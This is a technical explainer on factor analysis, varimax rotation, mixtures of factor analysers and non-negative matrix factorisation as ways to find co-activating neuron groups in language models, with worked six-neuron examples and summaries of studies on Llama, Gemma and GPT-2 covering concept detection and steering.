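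A factor needs at least three neurons before the data determine its loadings, which measure how strongly each neuron depends on it. Two neurons have only one covariance, which fixes the product of their loadings but not the loadings themselves. If the two are exact duplicates, a factor devoted to them leaves neither neuron any private variance, and the likelihood grows without limit. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum for the private variances in Ψ. PCA ranks such a pair very low, whereas factor analysis may use a factor for it.

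### A noisy seventh neuron

If we add a seventh neuron to the example, with a variance of 10 and no connection to the other six, PCA makes it PC1, because its variance is larger than the 4.1 of the "all six together" component. The new PC1 accounts for 53 per cent of the total variance, although it reflects no co-activation. Factor analysis gives the neuron loadings of zero and a private variance of 10, and leaves the other neurons' loadings unchanged.

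Probabilistic PCA lies between the two methods. It uses the factor model but requires the same private variance σ² for every neuron, so Ψ = σ²I. Its best fit uses the leading principal components as factors and sets σ² to the average of the remaining eigenvalues. On the original six neurons it gives the same answer as factor analysis, since all their private variances really are 0.5. With the seventh neuron included and two factors allowed, it behaves like PCA:

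| | PCA | Probabilistic PCA | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | Neuron 7 alone | Neuron 7 alone | All six together |
| Second pattern | All six together | All six together | One group minus the other |
| Private variance of neuron 7 | Not separated | 0.98 | 10 |

Rescaling the neurons to unit variance before PCA would also have moved neuron 7 down to third place, with an eigenvalue of 1. Factor analysis doesn't require a decision about whether to rescale, because multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its loadings by ten and its private variance by a hundred, and changes nothing else.

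The advantage of factor analysis over PCA shrinks as more neurons share each factor. With 50 neurons in each group instead of three, the two group patterns have eigenvalues of 60.5 and 40.5, private variance contributes only 0.5 to each, and neuron 7 falls to third place without any rescaling. Rohe and Zeng (2020) make the same point more generally in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. PCA is biased because it does not correct for the excess on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but under their assumptions the bias disappears as the data table grows. The choice between PCA and factor analysis may therefore matter little for a pattern that involves hundreds of neurons in a layer of 14,336, but it matters for small groups and for neurons with unusually large variances.

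### Spikes on the same tokens

Factor analysis filters out a neuron with extreme values only if no other neuron has extreme values on the same tokens. Suppose neuron 7's variance of 10 comes from ordinary noise, which contributes 1, and from a value of 1,000 on nine tokens in a million, which contributes 9. An eighth neuron has the same noise variance and also reaches 1,000 on nine tokens. If the two neurons spike on different tokens, they have almost no covariance, and factor analysis counts both sets of spikes as private variance.

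If the spikes fall on the same nine tokens, the covariance is 9 and the correlation 0.9. Factor analysis then needs a common factor for the pair, for example with a loading of 3 on each neuron, even though the two are unrelated on the other 999,991 tokens. In a model with only two factors, the spiking pair can displace a real group. Giving one factor to the pair and one to neurons 1 to 3 raises the log-likelihood by 1.51 per token over a model without factors, while using both for the two original groups raises it by only 1.36.

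The factor correctly describes the covariances, since the two neurons do vary together, but it is not a variable that drives both neurons throughout the text. Massive activations, the extremely large values that appear in a few residual-stream coordinates on a few tokens, have this form.

### Why the loadings are fixed only up to rotation

Let Q be any rotation of the factors, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing W by WQ gives

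(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ + Ψ = WQQᵀWᵀ + Ψ = WWᵀ + Ψ

Replacing W with WQ leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. A normal distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so the probability of any data is also unchanged, and no amount of text can be used to choose between W and WQ. The factors in the six-neuron table are one of infinitely many sets that fit equally well.

Unlike PCA, factor analysis has no rule for choosing its axes. It determines the private variances and the subspace that the columns of W span, but not the axes within that subspace. Rohe and Zeng trace the formal version of this objection back to Anderson and Rubin (1956). They also point out an oddity in statistics textbooks, which explain that all rotations fit equally well and then recommend rotating the factors to make them easier to interpret.

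### Varimax

The usual rotation is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. To reach a simple structure, it looks for the axes on which the squared loadings are most unequal. In symbols, it chooses the rotation that maximises

v = Σⱼ [(1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ²)²]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor j. In the six-neuron table, every squared loading on factor 1 is 0.6 and every one on factor 2 is 0.4, so both variances are zero and v is as low as it can be. Rotating the two factors by an angle θ gives

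v = 0.48 sin²(2θ)

This is largest at 45 degrees. At that angle, neurons 1 to 3 have a loading of (0.775 + 0.632)/√2 on one factor and (0.775 − 0.632)/√2 on the other:

| Neurons | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The two groups are now easy to read off, unlike in the principal components or the unrotated factors. The small loadings of 0.10 are a side effect of varimax, which keeps its factors uncorrelated. Because the two causes have a correlation of 0.2, each factor needs small loadings on the other factor's group to account for the covariance between the groups. Oblique rotations, which allow correlated factors, can recover loadings of exactly 1 and 0 here, but they also require estimating the correlations between factors.

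### When the data do determine the axes

The proof that rotation makes no difference assumes that the factors are normally distributed. Rohe and Zeng argue that if the factors have some other distribution, the right axes can be detectable in the data, and that varimax finds them. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables must be normal if rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. So if independent factors are not normal, some rotations will change their joint distribution.

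Suppose each factor stands for a feature that is absent on most tokens. On a scatter plot of two factors, most tokens lie near the origin, some lie along each axis, and few have large values of both, so the points form a cross. Principal components may show the cross at a slant, and rotating it until the arms line up with the axes recovers the factors. The psychologist Louis Thurstone was already using plots like this as a check in the 1940s. He found axes convincing only if the points formed such streaks, and warned that a round, even cloud seldom gives a clear interpretation wherever one draws the axes.

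Varimax finds the cross because it works with fourth powers. The kurtosis κ of a variable is its average fourth power around the mean divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. If z₁ and z₂ are independent factors with a variance of 1 and kurtoses 3 + e₁ and 3 + e₂, then on axes turned by θ from the true ones the two excess kurtoses add up to

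(e₁ + e₂)(1 − ½ sin²(2θ))

Varimax, applied to the factor scores, maximises this sum. If e₁ and e₂ are positive, the maximum is at θ = 0, where each axis is one true factor. If both are zero, every angle is equally good, as with normally distributed factors. If both are negative, the maximum is at θ = 45 degrees, where each axis mixes the two factors equally.

Rohe and Zeng state the following conditions for recovering the factors, apart from their order and signs:

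- The samples, here tokens, are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The factors are independent of one another, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.
- Every factor has a kurtosis above 3 (statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic).

They also set each factor's variance to 1, which loses no generality because the loadings can absorb the scale. Rare features easily meet the kurtosis condition. They prove that any variable that is exactly zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. A feature that is present on one token in a hundred, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of 98.

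The other conditions are less likely to hold in a language model. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and neither are features, since a passage about football is likely to contain names and scores. The correlated causes in the six-neuron example break the independence condition. If a layer represents many more features than the factor model has factors, each factor will combine several features.

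Seeking high kurtosis also has a drawback, because it makes varimax strongly favour axes that isolate a few extreme tokens. A component that is large on one token in a million has a kurtosis of about a million. Rohe and Zeng restrict the tails of the factors in their main theorem, and they met this problem in their own demonstration on 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words. They computed 50 principal components and discarded twelve that were dominated by a few articles. After looking at the remaining spectrum, they rotated the first eight.

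Later work also assumes independent, leptokurtic factors. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines how varimax behaves as the number of factors grows or the excess kurtosis shrinks towards zero, and derives conditions under which it succeeds or fails. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proposes finding the rotated axes one at a time instead of all together.

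The argument about rare features concerns rotating the scores, which have one value per token. Most software instead rotates the loadings, as in the six-neuron example, which assumes that each factor involves few neurons. Rohe and Zeng's procedure rotates the two separately. Rotating the scores would work well for a feature that is rare in the text but spread over most of a layer, whereas rotating the loadings would fail.

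### What pairwise correlations say about the factors

Neuroscientists face the same choice between listing pairs and fitting factors, and they have worked out how the two are related. Umakantha, Morina and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging neuronal correlations and dimensionality reduction*, compared the mean and standard deviation of all pairwise correlations with three quantities from factor analysis:

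- Loading similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when all neurons have loadings of the same sign and similar size on a factor.
- Percent shared variance is the share of a neuron's variance that comes from the factors, averaged over neurons.
- Dimensionality is the number of factors needed to explain the shared variance.

They chose factor analysis over PCA because PCA does not separate shared from private variability. With a single factor, the correlation between neurons i and j is

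ρᵢⱼ = √(φᵢφⱼ) × sign(wᵢwⱼ)

where φ is a neuron's shared variance as a proportion and w is its loading. The shared variance sets the size of the correlation, and the loadings set only its sign. If all loadings have the same sign and all neurons have the same shared variance, every correlation equals that shared variance, so the spread is zero. If half the loadings are negative, positive and negative correlations nearly cancel in the mean, and the spread is large. In both cases

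shared variance ≈ √(mean² + standard deviation²)

Applied to six neurons, the formulas give:

| Arrangement | Mean correlation | Standard deviation | √(mean² + SD²) | True shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, all loadings positive | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| One factor, three loadings negative | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 67% |
| One weaker factor, all loadings positive | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 33% |
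| Two groups with separate factors | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 67% |
| Two groups, causes correlated at 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 67% |

The last arrangement is the running example. Its neurons share twice as much of their variance as those with the single weaker factor. The mean correlation is almost the same in both arrangements, but the standard deviation distinguishes them. The last two rows also show that the square-root rule underestimates the shared variance when there is more than one factor. Umakantha and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. When the shared variance is held constant, adding factors usually lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, because two neurons may move together on one factor and in opposite directions on another. The strongest factor has the most influence on both.

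They then reanalysed recordings from visual area V4 of two macaques. Earlier studies had found that the mean correlation falls when the animal attends to the part of the visual field that the neurons respond to, and had often attributed this to weaker shared input. In the combined data from both animals, all three quantities fell. The change in dimensionality was small and, on its own, would have raised the correlations. Only the fall in shared variance was statistically significant in each animal separately. In recordings from another visual area, V1, the mean and spread also fell, but the factor quantities changed differently.

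As Umakantha and colleagues note, these relations are properties of covariance matrices in general, so they also hold for artificial neurons. Mean correlations such as those in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* are therefore compatible with one weak factor or several stronger ones, and reporting the spread of the correlations alongside the mean would narrow the possibilities. The interpretation transfers less easily, because the brain studies measure how responses vary when the same stimulus is repeated. A language model gives practically the same activations each time it processes the same text, so correlations between its neurons reflect differences between tokens.

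The brain recordings also suggest that a sample of neurons may be enough to find the strongest factors. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns in visual cortex and simulated networks, and that these patterns extended to larger parts of the network. It is unknown whether the same is true of a feed-forward layer, where a group may involve a dozen neurons out of thousands.

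### Mixtures of factor analysers in Llama and Gemma

There appears to be no published factor analysis of the feed-forward neurons of a language model. The closest work is on the residual stream. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted many factor models at once to Llama-3.1-8B and to Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model from Google. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the space of activations into K regions and gives each its own centre and its own factors. A token in region r has the activation vector

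x = μᵣ + Wᵣzᵣ + ε

The covariance within region r is WᵣWᵣᵀ + Ψ, with the same Ψ for all regions. The model gives each token a probability of belonging to each region, based on how common the region is and how well its centre and factors explain the token's vector.

Two coordinates that are both high in one region and both low in another are correlated over the whole text, even if they are unrelated within each region. A single factor model has to describe that correlation with a common factor, while the mixture can describe it with the positions of the centres and use the factors only for variation within a region.

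Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on two layers of each language model, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and always 10 factors per region. Each used 100 million activations from the Pile. They set the initial centres with K-means, a standard clustering method, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, loadings and noise together.

For Llama, the mixture has 32,000 centres with 10 factors each, over 4,096 coordinates. That comes to about 1.4 billion numbers per layer, while the full list of coordinate pairs has only 8.4 million entries. The mixture is too large to be a short summary of co-activation because it describes a different covariance matrix in every region.

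#### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, label 250 regions from each mixture. Some regions were narrow and covered a single word or pattern, such as the token "National" in different contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme, such as film genres. In Gemma, mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones, while in Llama most regions remained broad even at 32,000. Factors in broad regions more often tracked meaning, and those in narrow regions more often tracked form, such as punctuation and capital letters.

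The labels for regions are more reliable than the labels for factors. Three human annotators agreed perfectly on which of 29 regions were broad, but their agreement on whether a factor was about meaning or form was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the reason may be that the loadings within a region are fixed only up to rotation. Shafran and colleagues applied no criterion such as varimax to choose a rotation, so a different training run could return different mixtures of the same factors.

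They recognise this and take the subspace spanned by a region's factors as the unit of interpretation. To test whether that subspace is meaningful, they compare a token with the ten nearest and ten farthest tokens in it, and ask annotators whether the near ones share a concept that the far ones lack. Rotation does not change distances, so the test does not depend on the choice of axes. This makes it better suited to the method than the lists of words they also give for single factors, though those lists can be striking. In the film region, one factor promotes "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", another "sitcom" and "television", and a third "detective" and "spy".

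One concept often spans several regions. Of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent shared a theme with all three.

#### Finding where a variable is stored

Localisation tests check whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries particular information. If a researcher replaces only that part with the corresponding part from another input, the model's answer should change accordingly. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of these tests. RAVEL covers facts about places, such as their continent or language, and MCQA covers the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The percentages below are accuracies. DAS (distributed alignment search) is a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

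| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
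| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat PCA in seven of the eight tests and the SAEs in all eight. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's training examples and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs had learned their directions from general text, so the mixtures' more relevant training data may explain part of their lead over the SAEs.

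Two smaller comparisons show more about what factor analysis itself contributes. A single factor analysis with the same number of factors matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35 per cent on MCQA in both models. On Gemma, using the mixture's centres without its factors also left the RAVEL results almost unchanged, but cut MCQA from 80 to 39 per cent. Either the centres or the factors alone were therefore enough for facts about places, while the answer's position required both.

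#### Steering

To steer the models, Shafran and colleagues moved activations partway towards a region's centre while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the region's theme. On Gemma, the median combined score was about twice that of SAE features, and on Llama it was about a third higher, apart from weaker results at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, as did the supervised technique ReFT-r1.

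These scores come from the centres alone, so they are evidence that clusters of activations make good targets for steering, but not that the factors do. The comparison also did not include plain K-means centres. Reconstruction error on new text is better evidence for the factors, since it was 1.3 to 1.5 times higher for K-means with the same number of clusters. Tokens within a region therefore vary along shared directions in the residual stream.

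## Non-negative matrix factorisation: additive groups of neurons

Factor analysis needs an extra rule, such as varimax, to choose its axes. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) narrows the choice by forbidding negative numbers. Each pattern is a set of neurons with loadings of zero or more, and NMF models each token's activations as a sum of these patterns in amounts of zero or more, so no pattern can cancel what another adds. If the fit is exact, a neuron with zero activation on a token therefore has zero loading in every pattern that contributes to that token's activations.

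### The model and its updates

In the notation of the factor model, NMF looks for

X ≈ ZWᵀ, with every entry of Z and W zero or more

Z holds the amount of each of the k patterns on each token, and W holds each neuron's loading in each pattern. The factorisation usually minimises the total squared error in reconstructing X. X contains the raw activations, because centring them would produce negative entries. The patterns must therefore reproduce the neurons' average activations as well as their variation, whereas PCA and factor analysis describe only the variation.

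Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave the standard way to fit the model. Start with positive random numbers in Z and W, then repeat two steps:

1. Multiply each entry of Z by the matching entry of XW divided by the matching entry of ZWᵀW.
2. Multiply each entry of W by the matching entry of XᵀZ divided by the matching entry of WZᵀZ.

In the first step, XW measures how strongly the data match each pattern, and ZWᵀW measures the same for the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too weak, the ratio of the first to the second is above 1 and the amount grows. Multiplying a non-negative amount by a ratio of non-negative numbers cannot make it negative, so the update preserves the constraint.

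Suppose W already contains two patterns with loadings of 1, one on neurons 1 to 3 and the other on neurons 4 to 6. A token has activations (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and both amounts start at 1. The data match the patterns with strengths 6 and 0, and the reconstruction matches them with strengths 3 and 3. Multiplying the amounts by the ratios, 6/3 = 2 and 0/3 = 0, gives the correct amounts, 2 and 0, in one step. The second amount can no longer change, because zero times any ratio is zero.

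Lee and Seung proved that neither step can increase the squared error. For each step, they construct a simpler curve that never falls below the error and touches it at the current values, and the update moves to that curve's lowest point. The updates may still miss the lowest possible error, because the error can have several separate low points when Z and W both vary, even though it has a single lowest value when either is fixed.

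### Why "one group minus the other" disappears

Take the six neurons with two causes again, without their private variation. Three invented tokens are enough:

| Token | Neurons 1 to 3 | Neurons 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 each | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 each |
| 3 | 1 each | 3 each |

NMF cannot produce a component like PC2 in the earlier example, which was one group minus the other, because such a component has negative loadings whichever group is subtracted.

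The "all six together" pattern doesn't fit either, even though it has no negative loadings. On token 1, any amount of it would activate neurons 4 to 6, and no other pattern could bring them back to zero. Its amount must therefore be zero on token 1 and, for the same reason, on token 2. The one remaining pattern can't match both tokens. The only exact answer with two patterns is the two groups, apart from their order and scale.

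The two causes may also be correlated. NMF does not require the amounts to be uncorrelated or the patterns to be at right angles, so it does not need the small stray loadings that varimax produced for correlated causes.

### When the answer is unique

The argument above relied on tokens 1 and 2, where one group fires without the other. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved a general version for images made of parts that can each take several positions. It has two main conditions:

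- Separability: for each part in each position, there is a pixel that lights up only when that part is in that position.
- Complete factorial sampling: the collection contains an image for every combination of positions.

Under these conditions, every exact factorisation with the right number of patterns recovers the true parts, up to order and scale. In a language model, separability means every group has at least one neuron that belongs to no other group. The sampling condition requires the text to activate the groups in every combination.

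Donoho and Stodden tested the theorem on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions. But the figure's torso appears in every drawing, which breaks the theorem's conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the patterns. Neurons that are active on every token could similarly appear in groups where they don't belong.

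*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a check that uses only the data. Data that k patterns fit exactly passes if there are k tokens and k neurons such that each token activates exactly one of those neurons and no two tokens activate the same one. In the table, tokens 1 and 2 meet this condition with neurons 1 and 4.

The same tokens and neurons give the answer without repeated updates. Neuron 1 has activations of 2, 0 and 1 on the three tokens. Multiplying each of these by token 1's activations, (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and dividing by 2, neuron 1's activation on token 1, gives the first group's whole contribution to the table.

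Now suppose that the second group fires only when the first does, and equally strongly:

| Token | Neurons 1 to 3 | Neurons 4 to 6 | Amounts of "first" and "second" | Amounts of "first" and "first plus second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 each | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 each | 1 each | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Both pairs of patterns fit exactly. The fit is also exact when the first group is paired with any mixture of the second group and up to an equal share of the first. The data determine the first pattern, which fires alone on token 1, but not the second. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies cases like this, where only some of the patterns are unique.

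Nested groups are probably common in language, because specific features tend to occur with general ones. If some neurons respond to all days of the week and others only to Monday, the Monday neurons fire only when the general ones do. NMF could then return a Monday group with or without the general neurons, and the quality of the fit would not show which grouping is right.

Separability is also a strong assumption for neurons. In topic modelling, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains, it means that every topic has characteristic words that no other topic uses. The review considers this reasonable up to a point but warns that the risk of it failing is sometimes considerable. Superposition increases the risk for neurons, because a neuron that helps to represent several features is not exclusive to any of them. Later theorems require weaker conditions,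 and *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits Huang and colleagues with relaxing separability considerably.

When separability holds, the factorisation is also easier to compute. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) describes an algorithm that, in this case, always finds an exact factorisation if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the table.

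### The number of patterns and the starting values

Changing k can change every NMF pattern, whereas PC1 is the same whether a researcher computes two components or a hundred. With k = 1, the best pattern for the three tokens in the first table loads on all six neurons, about twice as heavily on neurons 4 to 6. With k = 2, the two groups replace that pattern. With k = 3, the third pattern is unnecessary and therefore arbitrary. It might duplicate one group, or combine both groups for tokens like the third.

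A group that appears at only one value of k is weak evidence about the model. Methods such as parallel analysis can help estimate how many patterns the data support, but they count directions of variance, so NMF may need a different number of additive groups.

The error can have several local minima, so the result also depends on the starting values. A common precaution is to repeat the fit from different random starts and trust only the groups that recur. If two runs fit equally well but return different groups, the data may be like the nested example, where more computation would not help.

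### Activation functions and semi-NMF

Plain NMF requires activations that are never negative, so whether it suits a language model depends on the nonlinear function φ in the feed-forward block:

| Function | Formula | Lowest value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | u if u is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | Many image models |
| GELU | u times the probability that a standard normal variable is below u | −0.17 | GPT-2 |
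| Gated SiLU | u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), multiplied by a second weighted sum of the block's inputs | No limit | Llama |

ReLU suits NMF well because its outputs are never negative and many are exactly zero. GELU can output small negative values. A gated block multiplies the activation function's output by a second weighted sum, which can have either sign, so a neuron's value can be strongly negative. This also applies to Gemma, which uses a gated form of GELU.

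Setting negative activations to zero changes little for GELU neurons but a lot for gated neurons. When a gated neuron's activation is −5, the block adds −5 times the neuron's output vector, and setting the activation to zero removes that contribution from the data.

Adding a constant to every activation avoids negative values without clipping, but it works poorly. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tried it on a standard set of simulated waveforms. The share of examples their method classified correctly fell from 0.590 to 0.503, about the same as for K-means clustering. Shifting also removes the zeros that a unique factorisation often depends on. If both groups of neurons had some activation on every token, each pattern could include a little of the other group, and infinitely many pairs of patterns would fit. Donoho and Stodden make a similar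 point about strictly positive data.

Ding and colleagues instead proposed semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts in Z non-negative but lets the loadings in W have either sign. They derived it from K-means, which approximates each data point by the centre of its cluster. In matrix form, K-means gives each token an amount of 1 for one pattern and 0 for all others. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative amounts, so a token can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

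Each round of fitting has two steps. With Z fixed, the best loadings have a direct formula, W = XᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. With W fixed, each amount is multiplied by

√( ([XW]₊ + Z[WᵀW]₋) / ([XW]₋ + Z[WᵀW]₊) )

where [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and [ ]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. Ding and colleagues start from K-means clusters and add 0.2 to every amount, since an amount of exactly zero could never change.

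Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, list several weaknesses of this update. Amounts that reach zero stay there, the denominator is sometimes zero, and the update converges more slowly than those that solve for one pattern's amounts at a time. They also prove that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even for a single pattern, and that sometimes no best answer exists.

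#### How little the sign rule achieves alone

Allowing negative loadings removes most of the protection that NMF offers. Gillis and Kumar proved that any factorisation with k patterns, including one from PCA, can be turned into a semi-NMF with k + 1 patterns and the same fit. The extra pattern is minus the sum of the others, so all the patterns sum to zero. Adding the same number to every amount on a token therefore leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough number makes all the amounts non-negative.

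In the six-neuron example, the two original patterns could be "all six together" and "first group minus second". The extra pattern is then minus their sum, with loadings of −2 on neurons 1 to 3 and 0 on the rest. A token with amounts of −1 and 2 on the original patterns starts with 0 on the extra one, and adding 1 to all three amounts gives 0, 3 and 1. The reconstruction is unchanged because the three patterns sum to zero, so non-negative amounts still allow a pattern of "one group minus the other".

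Semi-NMF does not give a unique factorisation even with two patterns. The patterns "first group minus half the second" and "second group minus half the first" also fit the three tokens of the original table exactly, with non-negative amounts. Donoho and Stodden point out that requiring non-negative amounts allows infinitely many factorisations.

Semi-NMF therefore needs another constraint to make its patterns meaningful, usually sparsity, which limits how many entries can be nonzero. If each pattern may include at most three of the six neurons, the mixed patterns are ruled out and only the two groups remain. The limit also rules out "first plus second" in the nested example, because that pattern would need six neurons. But the answer then depends on the limit, since a researcher who allowed six neurons per pattern would have no reason to prefer one solution to the other.

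*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF because the internal representations of a model for text and images contain both positive and negative values. It encourages sparsity by penalising large amounts, so that each input uses only a few patterns. Without such a penalty, the amounts are dense. In Ding and colleagues' tests of semi-NMF on seven datasets, between 82 and nearly 100 per cent of the amounts were above zero.

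### From faces to feed-forward layers

Lee and Seung popularised NMF with a 1999 article in *Nature* that applied it to photographs of faces. The patterns it found resembled eyes, noses and mouths, while those from PCA resembled distorted whole faces.

Olah and colleagues applied NMF to neurons in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They arranged the activations of a layer of ReLU neurons in an image classifier into a table, with one row for each position in a picture and one column for each neuron. NMF reduced the layer's hundreds of neurons to a handful of groups, and they generated an image to show what each group responds to. They had to run a new factorisation for each picture.

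Jay Alammar's Ecco (2021), an open-source library, applied NMF to the feed-forward neurons of language models. It records the activations while a model processes or generates a passage, factorises them into patterns, and colours each token by the strength of a chosen pattern. DistilGPT-2, a small model of the kind Ecco supports, has 18,432 feed-forward neurons, so ten patterns are much easier to look through than the individual neurons. This is useful for exploring a passage, but a hundred or so tokens are too few to tell whether neurons that activate together there would also do so in other texts. The colours also do not show whether the group affects the model's output.

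### Semi-NMF on the neurons of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) tested whether the groups match concepts and whether they affect the output. They applied semi-NMF to feed-forward activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with k set to 100, 200, 300 or 400.

Their algorithm adds a "winner-take-all" rule to Ding and colleagues' updates:

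1. Fill Z with random numbers between 0 and 1, and W with normally distributed ones.
2. Compute the best loadings for the current amounts, with a small constant added to keep the calculation stable.
3. In each pattern, keep the 1 per cent of loadings that are largest in size, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
4. Update the amounts with the multiplicative rule.
5. Scale each pattern's amounts to a standard length, and adjust its loadings to compensate.
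6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the result settles, which took about 3,300 rounds on average for Llama.

One per cent of a Llama layer is about 143 neurons. The limit for GPT-2, which has smaller layers, was 5 per cent. Within each model, the limit is the same for every pattern, whether the true group has a dozen neurons or a thousand.

The dataset had only 200 sentences, ten written by GPT-4o-mini for each of 20 concepts. That is probably a few thousand tokens, fewer than the number of neurons in a Llama layer. A pattern fitted to so little text may reflect chance, so it matters that the tests used new sentences.

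#### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues looked up the tokens where a pattern was strongest to find out what it responds to. GPT-4o-mini then described what the contexts of these tokens had in common, such as "historical documentation" or the word "resonate". For each description, they generated five new sentences expressing the concept and five neutral ones.

For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the pattern and any token's activations. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The score is

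log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

The score is positive when the pattern matches the concept sentences better. More than 75 per cent of the patterns had positive scores across the layers and models. A pattern unrelated to its description would have a positive score about half the time, so this result is good evidence for the patterns as a whole, but it does not mean that three quarters of the descriptions are right.

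The strength of the match varied greatly between layers. In Llama, with 100 patterns, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because fewer attention blocks have mixed information from different tokens. Using more patterns usually improved the scores but worsened them in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because there were more patterns than concepts represented by that layer in those sentences.

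The patterns scored about as well as, or better than, features from large public SAEs. They also scored higher than 100-feature SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison controls for the amount of data, but it favours semi-NMF because SAEs normally learn from far more text. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these SAEs to find good settings and found the training unstable.

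#### Steering the output

A pattern of neurons also defines a direction in the residual stream, which is W_out multiplied by the pattern's loadings. Shafran and colleagues added this direction to the activations, using the same prompt and judge as in the mixture study. They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per pattern. GPT-4o-mini rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. They kept each pattern's best result across the strengths and signs.

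They compared 100 semi-NMF patterns with SAE features and with difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a concept. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, although it was fitted without concept labels.

The scores were nevertheless low in absolute terms. On Llama, the average combined score, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. For later layers, the descriptions came from the words that each direction promotes most directly, which makes success easier than if they had come from the input text. The comparison between methods is still fair because this applied to all of them.

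Shafran and colleagues left PCA out of the steering test because it had been weaker than SAEs at influencing a model's output in earlier benchmarks. Without PCA, the test cannot show how much of the advantage comes from non-negative amounts, from sparse loadings, or from decomposing neurons rather than training an SAE. Principal components of the same activations, reduced to their largest 1 per cent of loadings, would have been an informative comparison.

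Their own tests suggest that sparsity matters for steering. These are the average scores on Llama when they kept different shares of the loadings:

| Test and layer | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, layer 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Steering, layer 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Steering, layer 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Detection, layer 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
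| Detection, layer 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Detection, layer 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

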